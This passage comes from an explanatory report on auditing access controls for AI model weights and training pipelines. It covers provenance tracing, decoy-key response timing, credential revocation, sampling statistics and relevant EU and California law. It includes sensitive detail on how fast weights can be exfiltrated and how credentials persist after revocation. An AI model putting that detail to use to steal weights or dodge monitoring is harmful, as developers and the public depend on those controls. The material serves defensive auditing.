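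The auditor first writes down which permissions the company's reach graph predicts, then logs in and looks for stored passwords, code that other accounts run, and jobs that can start under another account. Before using anything they find, the auditor asks its owner for approval. If the graph predicts five permissions and the auditor gets nine, the graph is missing at least one arrow, and the company should look for the same gap around similar accounts.

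### Tracing a released model

This test starts with the file that customers download, because someone may have replaced it after it left the company's registry.

1. The auditor hashes the file and finds the provenance record that contains this hash.
2. The auditor checks the record's signature and who made it.
3. The record gives the hashes of the training set, code, settings and any base model. The auditor finds the approval for each.
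4. The auditor confirms that each approver had the authority to approve, was not the requester, and decided before the job started.
5. The auditor compares the training set's hash with the data store's own log of what it sent.

The auditor should also work in the other direction, by choosing one data file and asking which released models were trained on it. If the team needs two weeks to answer, it would need about as long to find the affected models after discovering poisoned data.

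### Timing the response to a decoy

The auditor puts a decoy key in a notebook, and a colleague tries to use it from an ordinary account on a Saturday. A senior manager has approved the test, but nobody has told the staff on call. The auditor records when the alert appears, when a person opens it, and when someone blocks the account.

Suppose these take 1, 39 and 78 minutes. The alert is fast, but a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy all 63 gigabytes of Soofi S in under nine minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the thief would have only about six gigabytes by the time of the block. The company can reduce how much is stolen by responding faster or by slowing the thief down.

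### Revoking a credential

For the last test, the auditor starts a small job, uses its identity token at several services, and obtains whatever further access the token allows. Five minutes later the auditor deletes the job and tries each kind of access once a minute. The results might look like this:

| What the auditor tries | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| The token, at the cluster's central server | After 1 minute |
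| The token, at a data store that checks tokens by itself | After 55 minutes |
| A 12-hour cloud session opened with the token | After 11 hours 55 minutes |
| A permanent key created during that session | Still works the next day |

The result depends on the slowest row, so this company has failed. Its administrators would probably have thought the matter was settled after the first minute. They need a way to end cloud sessions early, and the role should never have allowed the job to create a key.

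### Four measures

The tests show how well the controls work on one day. To see whether the controls are improving, a company can calculate the same few figures every month.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing share | Permissions that are always on, divided by all permissions that identities hold or can request | 9,000 of 12,000, or 75% |
| Median token life | The middle lifetime when all valid credentials are in order from shortest to longest | One hour |
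| Traceable share | Logged actions that the auditor can link to one person or job, divided by all logged actions in the sample | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Time to revocation | The time from a credential's leak until the last service refuses it | 1,069 days for the storage token that Microsoft leaked |

All four metrics can make security look better than it is. The standing share counts access to public text and access to finished weights equally, so the share for weights should be reported separately. The median lifetime hides exceptions. If a company has 99 one-hour tokens and one permanent key, the median is still one hour, so the company should also report the longest lifetime.

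The traceable share leaves out actions that never reached the log. To estimate how many are missing, the auditor can perform 20 known actions and then look for them in the log. Time to revocation looks much shorter if a company counts from the day it learned of the leak, a method that gives two days for Microsoft.

### How far to trust a sample

A company with 12,000 permissions can't easily check them all by hand, because at five minutes each that would take 1,000 hours. Checking a sample of 60 would take five hours.

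If 5% of the permissions are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong permission about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 are right is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

Rarer mistakes need much larger samples:

| Wrong permissions among 12,000 | Number to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 600 (5%) | 59 |
| 120 (1%) | About 295 |
| 12 (0.1%) | About 2,650 |
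| 1 | 11,400 |

If all 60 sampled permissions are right, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 12,000 are wrong. But more than 500 could still be wrong, and a single one can be enough for a serious breach. At Hugging Face, one connector's account gave the intruding agents administrator rights on several clusters. A random sample of 60 has only a 0.5% chance of including any particular permission.

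The auditor should therefore check every permission that someone could use by itself to do serious harm, and sample only the rest. These are the permissions to read or replace weights, publish models, sign tokens, grant access and switch off logs. Checking 150 of them takes 12.5 hours. RAND lists 19 controls for model weights, which can serve as a checklist for this part. They include regular backups, and the auditor has to check the permissions on each backup too.

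The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks permissions one by one. Suppose the 12,000 permissions belong to 600 accounts with 20 each, and all the wrong ones belong to 30 neglected accounts. An auditor who picks three accounts and checks everything in them also checks 60 permissions, but has only a 14% chance of finding a wrong one. The list to sample from should come directly from the systems that enforce the permissions, since the company's table may omit forgotten accounts.

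### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply, but signing it is voluntary.

Under Measure 6.1 of the code, a signatory states which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code compares the outsiders to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 4 then lists security measures, including these:

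- **4.2:** "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" (parameters here means weights).
- **4.3:** "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters", with a check at least every six months.
- **4.4:** background checks on people who may get access to unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.
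- **4.5:** regular independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate".

Signatories judge for themselves whether their expertise is adequate, so the last provision may never bring in an outside reviewer. Six months between checks is also a long time, given that LiteLLM's attacker used the leaked key after 136 days. The appendix sets no limit on how long a credential may last. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and the security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

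California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Section 22757.12(a)(7), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as a milder successor to a bill that the governor had vetoed.

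The law doesn't prescribe those practices, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about doing so. This gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. A developer can still weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic weakened one in 2025, when it narrowed the group of insiders its security had to stop.

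SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death, injury or another serious harm in the law's definition. A theft might therefore go unreported if the thief quietly kept the copied weights. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a US think tank.

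In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law must register from January 2029, although a later order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. They can also apply for a state credential, but developers don't have to hire an auditor. The main incentive to do so is that an audit may reduce a company's liability for harm.

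California may go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### What official guidance advises

Official advice is more specific than the law about access. Booth and colleagues, whose guidance NIST published as SP 800-218A, give each provision a number that auditors can cite:

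- **PO.5.1, R3:** protect training pipelines and model registries "according to the principle of least privilege".
- **PO.5.1, R6:** "Continuously monitor each environment for plaintext secrets."
- **PS.1.1, R4:** "Permit indirect access only to model weights."
- **PS.1.3, R4:** add protections for weights in proportion to the risk, such as "multi-party authorization".
- **PS.3.2, R1:** track the provenance of a model and its components.

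An R marks a recommendation, and a C marks something to consider. PS.1.1 C1, for instance, suggests preventing all human access to weights. The guidance is voluntary for companies and serves as a starting point for planning, not a checklist. None of the provisions above sets a figure, such as a maximum token lifetime, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same pipeline.

NIST's planned control overlays may be more precise, because they adapt its detailed catalogue of security controls to AI. In a January outline, NIST (2026) gave sample wording for control AC-06, on least privilege, that would require organisations to authorise "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines". The sample is for companies that use AI to make predictions, such as when a machine will fail. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a separate overlay for AI developers,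 which would link the catalogue to the practices Booth and colleagues recommend.

NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, its project page still had only a concept paper and the January outline.

The most detailed advice on training data is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed provenance database with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes", so that nobody can alter data unnoticed. Each revision should be "signed by the person who made the change". In a pipeline where programs make most changes, the nearest equivalent is a signature from the program and a record of who approved its code. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it applies equally to those that develop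 it.

| Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Enforceable since August | Evidence that protection is adequate |
| SB 53 | Law | In force since January | Proof that practice matches the published framework |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law on auditors | Signed in September, not yet fully in effect | Nothing, as the duties fall on the auditor |
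| EU code of practice | Voluntary commitment | In use | The registry of weights and the six-monthly access checks |
| SP 800-218A | Advice | Current | Results of searches for plaintext secrets |
| NIST control overlays | Unfinished advice | Outline only | Nothing yet |
| *AI Data Security* | Advice | Current | The signed ledger of data changes |

### What outsiders can verify

Without a company's help, outsiders can verify little. They can check the signature on a published model, search public code for leaked keys and read the company's security framework, but they can't see who has access to unreleased weights or whether anyone reads the alerts. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights but withheld caveats on six, so readers can't tell how well those six work.

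Regulators can learn more. Under Measure 7.3 of the EU code, signatories describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, and Measure 7.4 adds reports from outside security reviews where confidentiality allows. But a company's own description doesn't show whether the measures work. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect their cybersecurity if they explain the removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the full text with what happened, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

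Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their controls secret. An intruder could use an access table to choose which account to steal, and a published alert threshold to copy slowly enough to avoid detection. Decoys stop working once attackers know where they are. Outside reviewers are also a security risk. In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview with the credentials of someone at an evaluation contractor.

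The argument for independent access is that a company testing itself chooses both the tests and which results to publish. Hurel and colleagues write that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave even well-intentioned developers with blind spots. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

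Outsiders discovered Microsoft's leaked storage token and both malicious LiteLLM releases, and an outside tip alerted Anthropic to its contractors' misuse of a key. This pattern partly reflects which incidents become public, since a company that finds and fixes its own leak may never mention it. Still, in each case the company's own checks had not stopped the problem first.

The arguments for secrecy and for independent testing are easier to reconcile than they seem, because secrecy matters most for the details of a system and independence for the test results. An auditor could work on the company's own computers, under a temporary account, and choose the samples without the company's involvement. The published report would give the date, the scope, how many forbidden actions succeeded, and how long the decoy and revocation tests took. An attacker learns little from knowing that 47 of 48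 forbidden actions failed and that the company has fixed the remaining fault.

A company could also publish the root hash of its audit log every day without revealing the records. An auditor could then confirm a year later that nobody has rewritten the log since.

Even a thorough audit covers only a limited period. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule during the week of the October attack, so an audit in September would have found the stricter rule in place. Unannounced tests and monthly measures reduce this problem. No audit can prove that nobody has already stolen a copy of the weights, particularly if the company didn't log past reads.

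### Measuring whether the controls prevent harm

A pipeline could pass every test and still be no safer than before if attackers used other routes. To find out how much harm the controls prevent, researchers would need to compare similar pipelines with and without them.

Researchers can test least privilege, short-lived tokens and a monitored audit trail by building eight otherwise identical versions of a pipeline, one for each combination of the three controls switched on or off. Attackers start from the same stolen credential in each version and try to copy the weights or alter the training data. The researchers record whether the attackers succeed, how long they take and whether the defenders notice. AI agents would make good attackers because they can repeat an attack many times without remembering the previous attempt.

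If a control cuts the attackers' success rate from 60% to 40%, the researchers need about 100 attacks with it and 100 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can test all three controls with the same 200 attacks by running 25 against each of the eight combinations of controls switched on or off, because each control is on in half of the attacks. The results would be weaker evidence about insiders, who know the real system and have colleagues they can persuade.

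Comparing real companies would avoid this artificiality, but breaches are too rare. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious breach each year and the controls halve that rate. A study would need about 900 companies with the controls and 900 without to detect the difference within a year, which is far more companies than train advanced models.

The evidence from earlier experiments is more limited, and none of it comes from a controlled comparison of how often attacks succeed. Moazen and colleagues ran software builds with and without tighter permissions, but they measured delays and failures, not successful attacks. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score threats with and without their vault. The two attacks on LiteLLM allow a before-and-after comparison, but the attackers used different methods and the company changed many controls at once. AI developers may have run a controlled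 comparison internally, but they would have the same reasons to keep it confidential as the rest of their security evidence.
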